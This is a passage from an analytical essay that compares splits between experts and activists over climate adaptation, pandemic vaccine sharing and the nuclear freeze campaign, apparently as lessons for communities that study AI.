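Ostrander describes mitigation specialists as mostly physicists, chemists and oceanographers, while adaptation researchers tended to come from geography, urban planning, sociology and emergency management. The physical scientists had more influence. This split resembles the one between computer scientists and social scientists who study AI.

Many poor countries wanted help with adaptation from the start, especially island states that could lose much of their land. Rich countries resisted. Lisa Schipper, a social scientist who attended many of the negotiations, recalls that rich countries avoided anything that might make them look responsible for the damage, because they feared having to pay for it. Developing countries also had fewer people in the negotiations and in the IPCC, according to Horstmann. So far, this fits the exclusion explanation well, because the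 people in most danger had the least say over the agenda, and the agenda neglected what they needed.

But exclusion does not explain why Gore and the environmental groups kept quiet about adaptation. Gore had no liability to avoid, and he opposed adaptation because he thought it would reduce the pressure to cut emissions. Some of the taboo's most prominent critics also had high status, since the four academics who wrote the *Nature* article worked at universities including Oxford and the London School of Economics. Fossil fuel lobbyists avoided adaptation too, because discussing it meant admitting that the planet was warming. The people who wanted to rely on adaptation alone were hardly outsiders either, as Schipper describes them as usually "super-privileged white men".

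Developing countries were also divided. Some of the larger ones seem to have feared that if they accepted money for adaptation, rich countries would expect them to limit their emissions in return. Oil exporters argued that they would have to adapt too, because the world would buy less oil. They got their losses covered in the same article of the convention as climate damage, which made progress for island states conditional on progress for oil producers. AI researchers might learn from this that a cause can be neglected without having a single powerful enemy.

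### How adaptation became respectable

Pielke and colleagues gave three reasons why the taboo could not last. First, emission cuts take decades to affect the climate, and past emissions had already made some warming unavoidable. Second, people were becoming more vulnerable for reasons unrelated to greenhouse gases, such as the growth of coastal towns. Third, those who would suffer most were demanding help. In 2002, developing countries had used the Delhi Declaration, a statement at that year's UN climate conference, to call for more attention to adaptation.

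The failure to cut emissions may have mattered just as much. In 2001 President George W. Bush announced that the United States would not implement the Kyoto Protocol, which required rich countries to cut emissions. The next UN agreement, the Marrakesh Accords, contained far more about adaptation than earlier ones. Schipper (2007), in *Climate Change Adaptation and Development*, attributes the surge of interest in adaptation partly to frustration with emissions policy and partly to evidence that the climate was already changing. Development agencies soon took up the subject too. The International Institute for Environment and Development (IIED) describes a London meeting in October 2001 at which climate scientists, relief workers and development specialists called for policies based on how poor communities already coped with a variable climate.

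Hurricane Katrina, which flooded New Orleans in 2005, made the danger of weak defences obvious to rich countries. In 2007 UN negotiators made adaptation a separate pillar of their work. The following year Gore told The Economist, "I used to think adaptation subtracted from our efforts on prevention." He said he had changed his mind because poor countries were vulnerable and needed help. Pielke (2008), in *Al Gore Comes Around on Adaptation*, welcomed this but warned that adaptation would remain an afterthought as long as governments treated it as something needed only because mitigation had failed.

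Gore's change of mind is evidence for the disagreement explanation. He was the most famous opponent of adaptation, and he revised his view of the facts while keeping his role in the movement. Pressure from poor countries probably helped persuade him, but they did not have to replace him first.

The split was only partly repaired. Singh and Bose (2018), writing from the developing countries' perspective in *History and Politics of Climate Change Adaptation*, said that governments had agreed to treat adaptation and mitigation equally but had not provided the money. By then poor countries were also seeking payment for damage they had already suffered.

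### Too little money for adaptation

Spending on mitigation rose as adaptation became respectable, whereas it might have fallen if adaptation had drawn attention or money away from it. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, tracks the climate finance that such countries provide or mobilise for developing ones. By its count, money for adaptation grew from about $10 billion in 2016 to $32 billion in 2022, and money for mitigation grew from about $42 billion to $70 billion. Mitigation funding might have grown faster if adaptation had received nothing, but these figures show no sign that either took money from the other.

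Funding for adaptation is still far below what is needed. In its 2025 *Adaptation Gap Report*, the UN Environment Programme estimated that developing countries will need $310 billion to $365 billion a year for adaptation by 2035. They received $26 billion in international public finance for it in 2023, down from $28 billion in 2022. At the 2021 climate conference in Glasgow, governments urged rich countries to double adaptation finance from its 2019 level by 2025, but the agency expected them to miss that goal.

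At the November 2025 conference in Belém, Brazil, governments called for efforts to at least triple adaptation finance by 2035, five years later than the poorest countries had wanted. They also adopted 59 voluntary indicators for measuring progress on adaptation. More than 80 countries had backed a plan for moving away from fossil fuels, but the final agreement left it out. Supporters of mitigation did worse than supporters of adaptation, but neither group won at the other's expense, because oil-producing countries had opposed the fossil fuel plan for their own reasons.

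Two weeks before the conference, Bill Gates, whose foundation is one of the largest funders of global health, revived the old argument in a memo called *Three Tough Truths About Climate*. He wrote that climate change would be serious, especially for the poorest people, but would not end civilisation, and that a "doomsday outlook" had led campaigners to focus too much on near-term emissions targets. He wanted them to judge policies by their effect on human welfare, and argued that health and prosperity were the best defences against a warmer climate. He cited researchers at the University of Chicago's Climate Impact Lab, who found that expected economic growth in poor countries would cut projected deaths from climate change by more than half.

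Gates still wanted emissions to reach zero and continued to back cleaner technology, but he told reporters that he would accept an extra tenth of a degree of warming if that would get rid of malaria. The climate scientist Michael Mann replied that Gates had it backwards, because there was no greater threat to developing countries than the climate crisis. They disagree partly about how much damage growth and adaptation can prevent, which also decides the result in the simple model, and partly about whether the choice is real. No donor can end malaria by accepting a tenth of a degree of warming, but a donor does have to decide whether the next million dollars goes to vaccines or to clean energy.

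President Donald Trump announced that Gates had admitted to being completely wrong about climate change and that the "hoax" was over. Gates called this a gigantic misreading. In 2006, Roberts had feared this kind of misreading by someone who already opposed emission cuts and was glad of an excuse. Experiments that average the responses of ordinary readers are not designed to detect that danger, because a memo can leave most people's opinions unchanged and still give a powerful opponent something to quote.

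## Do pandemic security and global health equity compete for the same resources?

Public health is also divided between people who prepare for a catastrophe and people who treat suffering that already exists. Pandemic preparedness has probably taken little aid away from malaria, tuberculosis and HIV, because donors have never spent much on it. Competition over vaccines has been much fiercer. Two countries can't use the same dose, and rich countries have usually got theirs first.

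### Two outlooks

In a 2010 article, the anthropologist Andrew Lakoff distinguished two "regimes" of global health. People working in global health security watch for future outbreaks that could disrupt any country. People working in humanitarian biomedicine treat diseases that are already killing people where health services are poor. The World Health Organization (WHO) does both, but otherwise the two fields look quite different.

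| | Global health security | Humanitarian biomedicine |
|---|---|---|
| Typical diseases | New strains of influenza, Ebola | HIV, tuberculosis, malaria |
| Institutions | National disease-control agencies, emergency planning offices | Medical charities, the Global Fund (which finances treatment for these three diseases) |
| Money | Mostly governments protecting their own populations | Aid budgets and philanthropists |
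| Professions | Virologists, epidemiologists, security officials | Doctors, nurses, aid workers, patient activists |
| Home countries | Mostly rich | Headquarters mostly in rich countries, patients in poor ones |

Nationality therefore divides the two professions less clearly than it divides the governments that have fought over viruses and vaccines, which disagree largely about whose security the system protects. In *Further reflections on “Two Regimes of Global Health”*, published in Humanity, Lakoff points out that the alarm systems are global but the responses are national. Stockpiled drugs, vaccine contracts and spare hospital capacity belong to wealthy countries. *Crisis! How emergency preparedness logic changes global health policy* (2018) adds that "security" in this field usually means the stability of states, not the safety of individuals.

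Lakoff was writing soon after the 2009 swine flu pandemic, when critics asked why governments had spent billions of euros on a disease that turned out to be mild. He thought officials had little choice once the warning had been issued. He wrote that if the virus had been as deadly as they first feared, people would have noticed how few countries the preparations covered.

### Why Indonesia withheld its viruses

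Indonesia had made a similar complaint a few years earlier. For half a century, countries had sent influenza samples to laboratories working with WHO, which chose the strains for manufacturers to use in vaccines. Garrett and Fidler (2007), in *Sharing H5N1 Viruses to Stop a Global Influenza Pandemic*, put annual vaccine production at 250 to 300 million doses, most of which went to people in developed countries. Indonesia had more human cases of H5N1 bird flu than any other country. Hong, in *Viral Sovereignty*, counts 116 cases between July 2005 and December 2007, 81% of them fatal.

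In late 2006 Indonesian officials learned that an Australian company was developing a vaccine from an Indonesian strain. Fidler's *Influenza Virus Samples, International Law, and Global Health Diplomacy* (2008) reports that WHO also acknowledged that others had sought patents on modified versions of shared viruses without asking the countries that supplied them. Indonesia stopped sending samples for most of 2007. Devex (2008) reported that Indonesian officials said foreign laboratories had repeatedly broken the guidelines on sharing. The officials did not object to companies using the virus if Indonesia got something in return. The American Society of International Law describes an agreement with the company Baxter that Indonesia hoped would give it rights over its samples and access to any resulting vaccine.

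Security specialists were alarmed because new samples were needed to see whether the virus was becoming easier to pass between people and to keep tests and vaccines up to date. The United States told the World Health Assembly, WHO's governing body, that every country had a duty to share viruses "without preconditions". In Project Syndicate's *When “Sovereignty” Risks Global Health*, the diplomat Richard Holbrooke and the journalist Laurie Garrett called Indonesia's claim to own its viruses "dangerous and morally reprehensible". *Health Diplomacy and the Enduring Relevance of Foreign Policy Interests* reports that Western governments also feared setting a precedent for "viral blackmail", and suggests that Indonesia's health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, was partly trying to appeal to voters at home.

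Indonesia based its claim on the Convention on Biological Diversity, which gives countries control over their genetic resources. Governments wrote that treaty partly to stop foreign companies from profiting from plants and animals that local people had looked after. Fidler objected that nobody in Indonesia had cultivated bird flu, and that the aim was to eradicate it. But he found no treaty that clearly obliged Indonesia to keep sharing samples when it stopped. Even the new international health rules that took effect in June 2007 did not expressly mention samples, though they required countries to report "public health information".

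The two sides mostly agreed about the facts but disagreed over whether a country could make its help conditional on getting some of the vaccine. Garrett and Fidler thought the refusal endangered everyone, yet they also called vaccine distribution inequitable and proposed a stockpile of more than 500 million doses in Hong Kong.

### The influenza bargain of 2011

Indonesia resumed some sharing in September 2007, but governments took until May 2011 to agree on new rules, the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework. Countries promised to share samples quickly. In return, companies that receive viruses from WHO's network must sign contracts with WHO. A vaccine manufacturer must accept at least two commitments from a list that includes donating at least 10% of its pandemic vaccine as it comes off the production line, reserving at least 10% for WHO at affordable prices, and licensing its technology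 to manufacturers in developing countries. Companies that use the network also jointly pay half of its running costs, a share WHO put at $28 million a year.

The two sides repaired their split through a bargain that gave the challengers enforceable promises without requiring either side to concede who owns a virus. The money has since paid for laboratories, surveillance and planning in dozens of poorer countries. The promise to supply vaccine is untested, because no influenza pandemic has occurred since 2009. That year rich countries had reserved most of the supply in advance, and WHO distributed about 78 million doses to 77 countries, mostly after infections had peaked. The contracts should improve on that, but they can't stop a government from banning exports until its own citizens are safe.

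The bargain also depended on Indonesia having a virus that rich countries feared. A country with a lot of malaria has nothing comparable to withhold. The framework covered only influenza, so it was no use when a coronavirus caused the next pandemic.

### Vaccines for COVID-19

In 2020 WHO and two vaccine organisations, Gavi and CEPI, set up COVAX to buy COVID-19 vaccines for many countries at once. It was supposed to share them in proportion to population until every participating country could protect 20% of its people. COVAX aimed to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of 2021 but delivered fewer than 1 billion. Rich countries had already signed their own contracts, some for enough vaccine to cover their populations several times over, and in the spring of 2021 India restricted exports from the factory COVAX relied on most.

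By the end of 2021, about three-quarters of people in high-income countries had received at least one dose of a COVID-19 vaccine, compared with fewer than one in ten in low-income countries. This gap is roughly what Lakoff had expected a severe pandemic to reveal. Still, COVAX delivered nearly 2 billion doses before it closed at the end of 2023, and Gavi cites an estimate that these prevented 2.7 million deaths in lower-income countries.

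India and South Africa wanted to increase the supply of COVID-19 vaccines, tests and treatments instead of dividing the existing supply. In October 2020 they asked the World Trade Organization to suspend patents and other intellectual property rights on them. More than 100 countries supported the proposal, and in May 2021 the United States backed it for vaccines. The European Union, Britain and Switzerland resisted, arguing that factories and expertise were scarcer than licences and that companies would invest less in the next vaccine if they could lose their rights to it.

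The compromise of June 2022 made it easier for developing countries to override vaccine patents for five years but left out tests and treatments. By then the world had more vaccine than it could use, so the decision can't show whether an early waiver would have saved lives.

### The unfinished Pandemic Agreement

The World Health Assembly adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025, which WHO describes as the first of its kind. *As Pandemic Talks Resume, EU Diplomat Sharply Criticises ‘Ideological Polarisation’* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that manufacturers would donate at least 10% of their vaccines, tests and treatments during a pandemic and reserve a further 10% for WHO at cost. But countries can't ratify the agreement until they have settled an annex on sharing pathogens and the resulting benefits. The annex talks extend Indonesia's old dispute to every pathogen that could cause a pandemic.

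Buder (2026), in *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*, compares the two main proposals. Under the Africa Group's "federated model", countries would keep control of their samples and raw data, and users would accept binding obligations early. Manufacturers would have to sign a contract with WHO before access. The European Union's "hybrid model" would connect existing laboratories and databases through common rules, with different kinds of access for different users. The EU and other industrialised countries say that requiring full contracts at the earliest stage of research would slow the work, burden small companies and tempt people to bypass the system.

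The EU's chief negotiator, Americo Zampetti, has called the developing countries' approach "transactional" and the annex "ideologically driven". Indonesia, which now speaks for the Group for Equity, an alliance of 33 mostly developing countries, replied that there was "nothing unusual about wanting to know what each side has committed to". Cullinan (2026), who quotes this reply in *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma*, says the EU opposes standard contracts. Buder, however, finds legally binding contracts in both proposals and thinks the dispute is about when the obligations begin and how much the annex should specify. If Buder is right, the two sides are closer than they sound. In May 2026 the Assembly extended the talks by a year and told negotiators to produce binding contracts.

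Developing countries want the terms settled in advance because a sample loses its bargaining value quickly. *Application of the Nagoya Protocol to veterinary pathogens* describes how Brazilian law restricted access to Zika virus samples in 2016. Negotiations over access became pointless once the virus reached Puerto Rico, where American researchers could easily obtain it. Cullinan (2026) reports in *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* that Pakistan answered the objection that samples can be obtained elsewhere in November 2026, saying that "availability somewhere" was not the same as timely and traceable access. This reply is fair for the first weeks of an outbreak, when a new virus may exist in only one country.

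The ninth round of talks ended on 13 November 2026 without agreement. According to News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026), the Brazilian co-chair reported considerable progress on both access and benefits. Negotiators plan to meet again in January, February and March, and want to finish before the Assembly in May 2027. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) quotes a note in the draft that raises the possibility of excluding influenza, which would leave it to the 2011 framework.

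Exclusion from the negotiations doesn't explain this rift very well. Every WHO member has a vote in the World Health Assembly, and more than 80 developing countries submitted their own draft contracts in December 2025. Many of these countries lack a vaccine industry, which more seats at the talks would not give them.

### Has preparedness taken money from existing diseases?

Pandemic preparedness received too little aid in 2019 to have taken much money from the treatment of existing diseases. The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, a research centre at the University of Washington, estimated that donors gave about $374 million for preparedness in developing countries that year. This was less than 1% of all health aid, and HIV received more than 20 times as much. Moving all of the preparedness money to other diseases would have increased their funding by only about 1%. The estimate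 excludes the far larger amount that rich countries spend on protecting themselves, but there is little reason to think they would otherwise have spent that money on clinics abroad.

The pandemic was a harder test because a new disease suddenly required billions of dollars. The institute estimated that $13.7 billion of health aid went to COVID-19 in 2020, of which $12.3 billion was new and $1.4 billion, about a tenth, came from existing health projects. These figures don't account for aid that donors would have pledged to other diseases without COVID-19, but they suggest that the emergency mostly enlarged the budget.

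Total health aid has since shrunk. In July 2025 the institute estimated that it would fall from $49.6 billion in 2024 to $39.1 billion in 2025, mainly because the United States had closed its aid agency and cancelled most of its programmes. That November, donors pledged $11.3 billion to the Global Fund, down from $15.7 billion three years earlier.

In recent cuts, pandemic preparedness and the treatment of existing diseases both lost money to priorities outside global health. In August 2025 the US government cancelled about $500 million of vaccine projects using mRNA, the technology behind some of the fastest-developed COVID-19 vaccines. WHO reduced its budget for 2026 and 2027 by about a fifth, and the United States formally left the organisation in January 2026. Britain is cutting its aid to 0.3% of national income by 2027 and has said that the savings will pay for defence.

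Scarcity may yet make pandemic security and global health equity compete for money, as the competition explanation predicts. At a summit in October 2026, health officials and drug company executives urged governments to fund preparedness as "biodefence", a national security asset rather than a discretionary health expense (Sassmannshausen 2026, *Treat Pandemic Preparedness As Strategic 'Biodefence', Industry And Health Leaders Urge*). That might protect preparedness from further cuts, but malaria programmes would still depend on the shrinking aid budget.

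### Clinics and laboratories that serve both

Many health specialists argue that pandemic security and global health equity don't have to compete, because the same staff and equipment can serve both. In July 2014 an infected traveller brought Ebola to Lagos, one of Africa's largest cities. Nigerian officials used the emergency centre and experienced staff of the country's polio campaign, followed up nearly 900 people who might have been exposed, and stopped the outbreak after 20 cases. Matthew Boyce and colleagues later examined Global Fund grants in ten countries and found that more than a third of the money supported laboratory testing, surveillance and other capabilities that countries also need in an outbreak.

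However, countries that contribute to shared surveillance aren't guaranteed a share of the protection it provides. In November 2021 South African scientists, many of whom had learned to track viruses by studying HIV, alerted the world to the Omicron variant of the coronavirus. Rich countries responded within days by banning travellers from southern Africa.

A clinic that handles both outbreaks and routine care can also neglect its usual patients in an emergency. In 2020 health services moved tuberculosis staff and testing machines to COVID-19, while lockdowns kept patients at home. The number of people newly diagnosed with tuberculosis fell from 7.1 million in 2019 to 5.8 million in 2020, although there was no sign that fewer people were catching it. Aid budgets do not record this diversion of staff and equipment. Preventing it would take enough spare capacity to handle an outbreak while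 keeping tuberculosis clinics open, which costs more than relying on the same staff for both.

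## Did expertise divide arms-control specialists from anti-nuclear activists?

Whether people get a hearing on nuclear weapons has depended largely on their expertise, but expertise is a poor predictor of their views. Specialists helped start most of the large campaigns against the bomb, usually after losing an argument with other specialists. The most lasting disagreement is over whether nuclear weapons prevent wars, and experts are on both sides.

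Disarmament means getting rid of weapons. In 1961 the strategists Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin defined arms control, roughly, as agreeing with an enemy on limits that make war less likely, less destructive or cheaper to prepare for. An arms controller may want to keep nuclear weapons, and may even support building a new missile if it would be harder to destroy in a surprise attack.

Arms controllers and disarmers often support the same treaty for different reasons. In *How to Save the World*, Meyer gives the example of the campaign against antiballistic missiles, which shoot down other missiles. Some campaigners wanted offensive weapons to keep their power to deter, because a country that could block retaliation might dare to strike first. Others hoped that stopping one weapon would help end the arms race. The 1972 treaty that limited these defences gave the first group most of what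 it wanted.

### The test-ban campaign

In the 1950s, open-air nuclear tests spread radioactive fallout that passed from grass to cows' milk and into children's bones. Scientists in St. Louis worked with volunteers to collect baby teeth, eventually about 300,000, and measured the radioactive strontium in them. Public alarm over fallout helped the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE), which the magazine editor Norman Cousins and peace campaigners founded in 1957. By 1958 it had 130 chapters and 25,000 members, according to Kretschmer.

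SANE lobbied, while the smaller Committee for Non-violent Action broke the law. One of its members, Albert Bigelow, tried to sail into a Pacific test zone. Meyer says the two groups specialised deliberately, partly to avoid competing.

SANE's worst quarrel in these years was over political loyalty. In 1960 Senator Thomas Dodd charged that communists had infiltrated the organisation. The Harvard Crimson reported that in November SANE's national committee ended the charters of its New York groups and set up new ones. Cousins said that SANE barred communists and anyone else who was not free to judge other countries by the standards they applied to the United States. SANE excluded them to protect its reputation, and several prominent members left in protest. Paradowski (2022), in *SANE (National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy)*, thinks Cousins's confused response to Dodd damaged the organisation.

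Women Strike for Peace, whose members mostly presented themselves as worried mothers, handled the same accusation differently. In 1962 a congressional committee asked its founder, Dagmar Wilson, whether she would keep communists out of the group, and she refused to promise that she would. The group's lack of credentials was an advantage here because it had no standing in Washington to protect, and the hearing made the congressmen look foolish.

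Cousins had more access to power than almost any campaigner since. Peace and Health Blog's *From the partial test ban treaty to a nuclear weapons free world* (2023) describes how, in November 1962, he offered to meet the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, on President Kennedy's behalf. He travelled between them for months, eased Khrushchev's suspicions and persuaded Kennedy to give a conciliatory speech. In *Looking Back*, the historian Lawrence Wittner calls Cousins's part in the resulting test ban treaty critical. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed it in August 1963. According to the National Security Archive (2003), they had spent years trying to agree on a complete ban but settled for one on tests in the atmosphere, underwater and in space.

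The treaty addressed fallout but not the arms race. Meyer points out that the number of tests rose after 1963 because governments moved them underground. According to The New York Review of Books, public support for the disarmament campaign disappeared because campaigners could find no other issue as effective as contaminated milk. SANE turned to the Vietnam War, which divided its members and contributed to Cousins's resignation.

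Meanwhile, arms control had become a profession. In 1961 the United States had set up an Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, whose staff worked on limiting weapons even when there were no protests. Meyer thinks that institutionalising arms control kept the subject alive inside government, but also let officials tell the public that the problem was being handled, which protected the arms race from protest.

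### A specialist turns to the public

Randall Forsberg recalled in American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Randall Forsberg, 1987* (1987) that she took a temporary typing job in 1968 at a new peace research institute in Stockholm. She was astonished to learn from what she typed that the superpowers had huge arsenals and were making no serious effort to reduce them. She decided to learn as much as government experts knew but to stay out of government and "turn my expertise outward instead of inward" by teaching activists and journalists. She later studied military policy at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and founded her own research institute.

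By 1979 Forsberg had lost faith in official arms control. The SALT II treaty, which President Carter had negotiated with the Soviet Union, capped long-range weapons but did not stop any of the new ones that either side was planning. Even so, it was in trouble in the Senate. She concluded that if such a weak treaty could meet so much opposition, its supporters needed a popular movement behind them.

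This fits Meyer's account of when anti-nuclear movements appear. Experts usually argue among themselves when they expect to be heard. A faction that is losing badly appeals to the public, more out of desperation than faith in democracy. Scientists who had built the first atomic bombs did this in 1945. Roger Molander, who had worked on nuclear policy for three presidents, did so in 1982, when his organisation Ground Zero held a week of talks, films and vigils in 650 communities.

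In December 1979 Forsberg addressed a conference of the Mobilization for Survival, a coalition of peace groups and local activists. Its main members already wanted the United States to stop making nuclear weapons even if the Soviet Union did not. According to Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, she told them that most Americans would agree if the Soviet Union had to stop too. She also wanted a single, moderately ambitious demand, because she thought a campaign against one missile would excite nobody and complete disarmament sounded utopian. She drafted a proposal calling on both countries to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, as a first step towards reducing them.

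In Benford's terms, this was an attempt to settle a dispute over resonance. Pacifists could keep believing in unilateral disarmament as long as they stopped leading with it. The organisers put their headquarters in St. Louis, away from the peace groups of the East Coast. They chose as coordinator Randall Kehler, who had gone to prison for refusing to cooperate with the draft but came across as clean-cut and conciliatory. Forsberg planned to win over peace groups first, then other organisations and the general public, and only then to enter electoral politics. Enthusiasts in western Massachusetts ignored the timetable and put a nuclear freeze proposal on the November 1980 ballot, where it won in 59 of 62 towns. The historian Henry Maar, in *A Force to be Reckoned With*, notes that it passed in 30 of the 33 communities that voted for Ronald Reagan on the same day.

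### What the specialists objected to

Arms-control specialists who criticized the freeze worried that it would stop even changes that made war less likely. Many of its other opponents were hawks who wanted more weapons.

Suppose two countries each have 100 missiles in underground silos, every missile carries ten warheads, and two warheads can destroy a silo. An attacker can then use 20 missiles, with 200 warheads, to destroy all 100 of the enemy's missiles and their 1,000 warheads, so each side has a reason to fire first in a crisis. If every missile carried only one warhead, the attacker would use all 100 of its missiles to destroy 50 of the defender's. A specialist who trusts this reasoning would want both countries to replace their ten-warhead missiles with single-warhead ones, even though a freeze would forbid producing the new missiles.

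Freeze supporters could use the same arithmetic, because the main new American missile at the time, the MX, carried ten warheads and a freeze would have stopped it. They doubted that governments allowed to modernise would build only the stabilising weapons. Their doubt had some basis, since ten years of arms-control negotiations had coincided with the spread of missiles carrying several warheads.

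Critics also objected that nobody could check whether the Soviet Union was complying. Supporters answered that a complete halt would be easier to verify than a complicated set of ceilings, because a single test flight would prove a violation. This argument was convincing for missile tests, which the United States could observe from a distance, but less so for warhead production, which can go on indoors.

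Critics also feared losing bargaining power. Reagan argued that a freeze would remove any incentive for the Soviets to negotiate reductions. Forsberg replied that Reagan had misdescribed the plan, which was to halt new types of weapon and then cut the old ones. She said he wanted small cuts while the new types went ahead. According to Maar, the labour federation AFL-CIO declined to support a freeze referendum in California in 1982 because it thought the Senate should ratify SALT II first. By late 1983 it supported the freeze.

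People needed technical knowledge to follow these disputes, but it couldn't settle them. Whether to ban all new weapons or negotiate over them one by one depends on what governments will do if they remain free to build some, and physicists have no special ability to predict that. The public favored the simpler plan, a freeze on all new weapons. Five polls in 1983 found average support of 72%, according to Wittner, and in 1982 voters approved the freeze in nine of the ten states where it was on the ballot.

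### The rally of 12 June 1982

Nearly a million people demonstrated in New York on 12 June 1982, during a special UN session on disarmament. It was then the largest political demonstration in American history. Members of the coalition that organised it had argued with one another for much of the previous 18 months.

Moderates wanted the rally to focus on the arms race. Older pacifist groups thought nuclear weapons were a symptom of a deeper problem, so a freeze alone would leave the causes of war untouched. Kyle Harvey describes this dispute in *American Anti-Nuclear Activism, 1975–1990* (2014). Kretschmer, who draws on Harvey's book, reports that radicals saw a "golden opportunity" to link nuclear technology with other injustices, while moderates believed a narrow message was most likely to achieve something. Both groups also wanted credit for leading the movement.

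The quarrel was also about race. In HuffPost's *June 12, 1982 and Obama's Trip to Hiroshima* (2016), the historian Vincent Intondi lists organisations of people of color that took part in the rally, including the National Black United Front, the Asian American Caucus for Disarmament and Hispanics for Survival and Disarmament. They formed their own coalition and called for unilateral disarmament and an end to both American military aggression in Central America and racism at home. David McReynolds of the War Resisters League complained that the rally was not about civil rights. John Collins, whose group Clergy and Laity Concerned had helped found the rally committee, called the peace and environmental movements "white and middle class and to a certain degree racist", meaning that many white activists didn't know how to work with other groups.

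Intondi may overstate the case in saying that the rally's planning committee, mostly from traditional peace groups, did not want minority participation. In The Nation's *Why the Spirit of June 12, 1982, Matters* (2022), an organiser recalled the coalition struggling over how to include more people of color in its leadership, which suggests that at least some members were trying to do so. Ross (2025), in *Book Review*, a summary of Intondi's later book on the rally, makes the narrower charge that minority-led groups had to fight their exclusion from the leadership.

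The Black United Front's leader, the Reverend Herbert Daughtry, met the committee, and by the day of the rally about half of the committee's leaders were Black. In a report on a seminar Intondi gave for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit, Deutchman says that the dispute nearly stopped the rally and that those who wanted to link disarmament with racism eventually won. They seem to have gained more in leadership positions than in demands, because the rally's theme, "Freeze the Arms Race—Fund Human Needs", connected military spending with poverty but kept the freeze and left out unilateral disarmament.

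These challengers already opposed nuclear weapons, often more radically than the people excluding them, so disagreement about the bomb can't explain their exclusion. Disagreement about the rest of the platform did make the exclusion easier to justify. Both sides marched once the challengers had a share of the leadership. This episode is better evidence for the exclusion explanation than anything in the dispute between activists and specialists.

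Historians disagree about how much the movement's quarrels harmed it. Harvey takes a relaxed view and writes of "experimentation, compromise, and difference". Wittner (2015), in *Kyle Harvey. American Anti-Nuclear Activism, 1975–1990. The Challenge of Peace*, read Harvey's evidence as showing that the infighting had been debilitating. The size of the rally supports Harvey's view, at least for 1982.

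### Congress takes up the freeze

For its first two years, the campaign avoided lobbying in Washington and asked local supporters to approach their own representatives. That changed in early 1982, when Senator Edward Kennedy and Representative Edward Markey decided to introduce a freeze resolution. They gathered about 150 sponsors in the House within two weeks, and reporters who had ignored the movement suddenly began covering it. Forsberg remembered some activists fearing that Congress would endorse the idea without acting on it and take away people's reason to keep working.

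The House rejected the resolution that August by 204 votes to 202. But in December, Congress withheld the money to build the first five MX missiles until Reagan produced an acceptable plan for where to put them. In *The Freeze Movement Versus Reagan*, Cockburn and Ridgeway (1983) credited the freeze with the first successful rebellion against a major weapons programme in American history, and doubted that Congress would accept any new plan.

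In May 1983 the House voted 278 to 149 for a freeze resolution that its sponsors had watered down. It was not binding, and it left the two governments to decide "when and how" to freeze. Later that month, the House voted 239 to 186 to release money for the MX. The House has 435 members, so at least 82 voted for both. "This just tore up the freeze movement," Forsberg said in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting interview. She took it as proof that support in Congress had been hollow.

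Support for the MX missile came partly from a deal. A presidential commission had recommended building 100 MX missiles and developing a small single-warhead missile. A group of Democrats that included Al Gore supported the MX in return for the small missile and a more serious effort at arms control. They were following the specialists' reasoning about which weapons are dangerous. A member who sincerely believed in that reasoning could vote for both the MX and the nuclear freeze resolution, which only asked for negotiations, but that sincerity didn't matter to activists who wanted the weapons stopped.

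The Senate rejected the freeze later that year. The Democrats put it in their 1984 platform, but according to Forsberg their leaders kept taking advice from traditional arms-control experts who thought it unworkable. Reagan won the election easily. Inside the movement, moderates lobbied politely for small reductions while radicals broke into secure sites, hammered on weapons and poured their own blood on them. Kretschmer, citing Meyer's 1990 history of the freeze, says the two wings grew more distrustful of each other as each tried to control the movement.

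Money also caused trouble. In California, the financier Harold Willens funded the referendum campaign and expected local activists to follow decisions made in Los Angeles. The campaign spent about $2 million on advertising, and one activist, whom Maar cites, complained that it had failed to build a network that could produce 100 letters at a moment's notice. Status also divided the activists, and this division had little to do with expertise.

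In 1987 the freeze campaign merged with SANE to form what Paradowski describes as the largest peace organisation in American history, which was renamed Peace Action in 1992. If the competition explanation is right, groups should fight more as donations and publicity shrink, but these two merged as the movement faded. It helped that each had what the other lacked, since SANE had a national office and the freeze had a network of local supporters. Some local activity also survived. Forsberg's institute listed 5,000 local peace groups in 1986, compared with a few hundred in the late 1970s.

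### Did the freeze change Reagan's policy?

Wittner makes the strongest claim for the freeze's influence. Reagan had opposed every nuclear arms agreement his predecessors negotiated. In April 1982, the month after the resolution reached Congress, he began to say that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". In the autumn of 1983 he told his secretary of state, George Shultz, that if arms control remained an issue, perhaps he should propose eliminating all nuclear weapons. Wittner adds that Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in 1985, had absorbed ideas from Western peace campaigners and scientists.

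Maar found in White House files that Reagan's staff studied the freeze movement closely. One aide, James Cicconi, argued that the administration would not co-opt any significant part of the movement unless it adopted "freeze language". In March 1983 Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a planned missile shield. The physicist Edward Teller had already recommended the technology to him as an answer to supporters of a freeze.

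Other historians credit Reagan himself. Paul Lettow, and Martin and Annelise Anderson, portray him as hating nuclear weapons and wanting to abolish them. J. Michael Hogan and Christian Peterson have each disputed the movement's influence. Reagan's proposal in November 1981 to remove a whole class of missiles from Europe is also awkward for Wittner, because it came before the freeze had attracted national attention. But large protests in Europe had already begun, and most observers thought the offer was meant to stall negotiations.

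The memos are good evidence that the movement changed what the administration said, but weaker evidence that it changed weapons policy, because officials who plan to co-opt a movement are trying to avoid giving it what it wants. Wittner's claim in his review of Harvey that Reagan scrapped his nuclear build-up goes too far, since the United States deployed 50 MX missiles from 1986. The 1987 treaty that eliminated medium-range missiles depended on the Soviet leader's willingness as well as Reagan's. Protest probably led Reagan to negotiate earlier and made an agreement more attractive domestically. Meyer rightly warns that politicians rarely admit to yielding to protesters, so their memoirs will understate such influence, but a lack of testimony isn't evidence of influence.

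### The language of nuclear strategy

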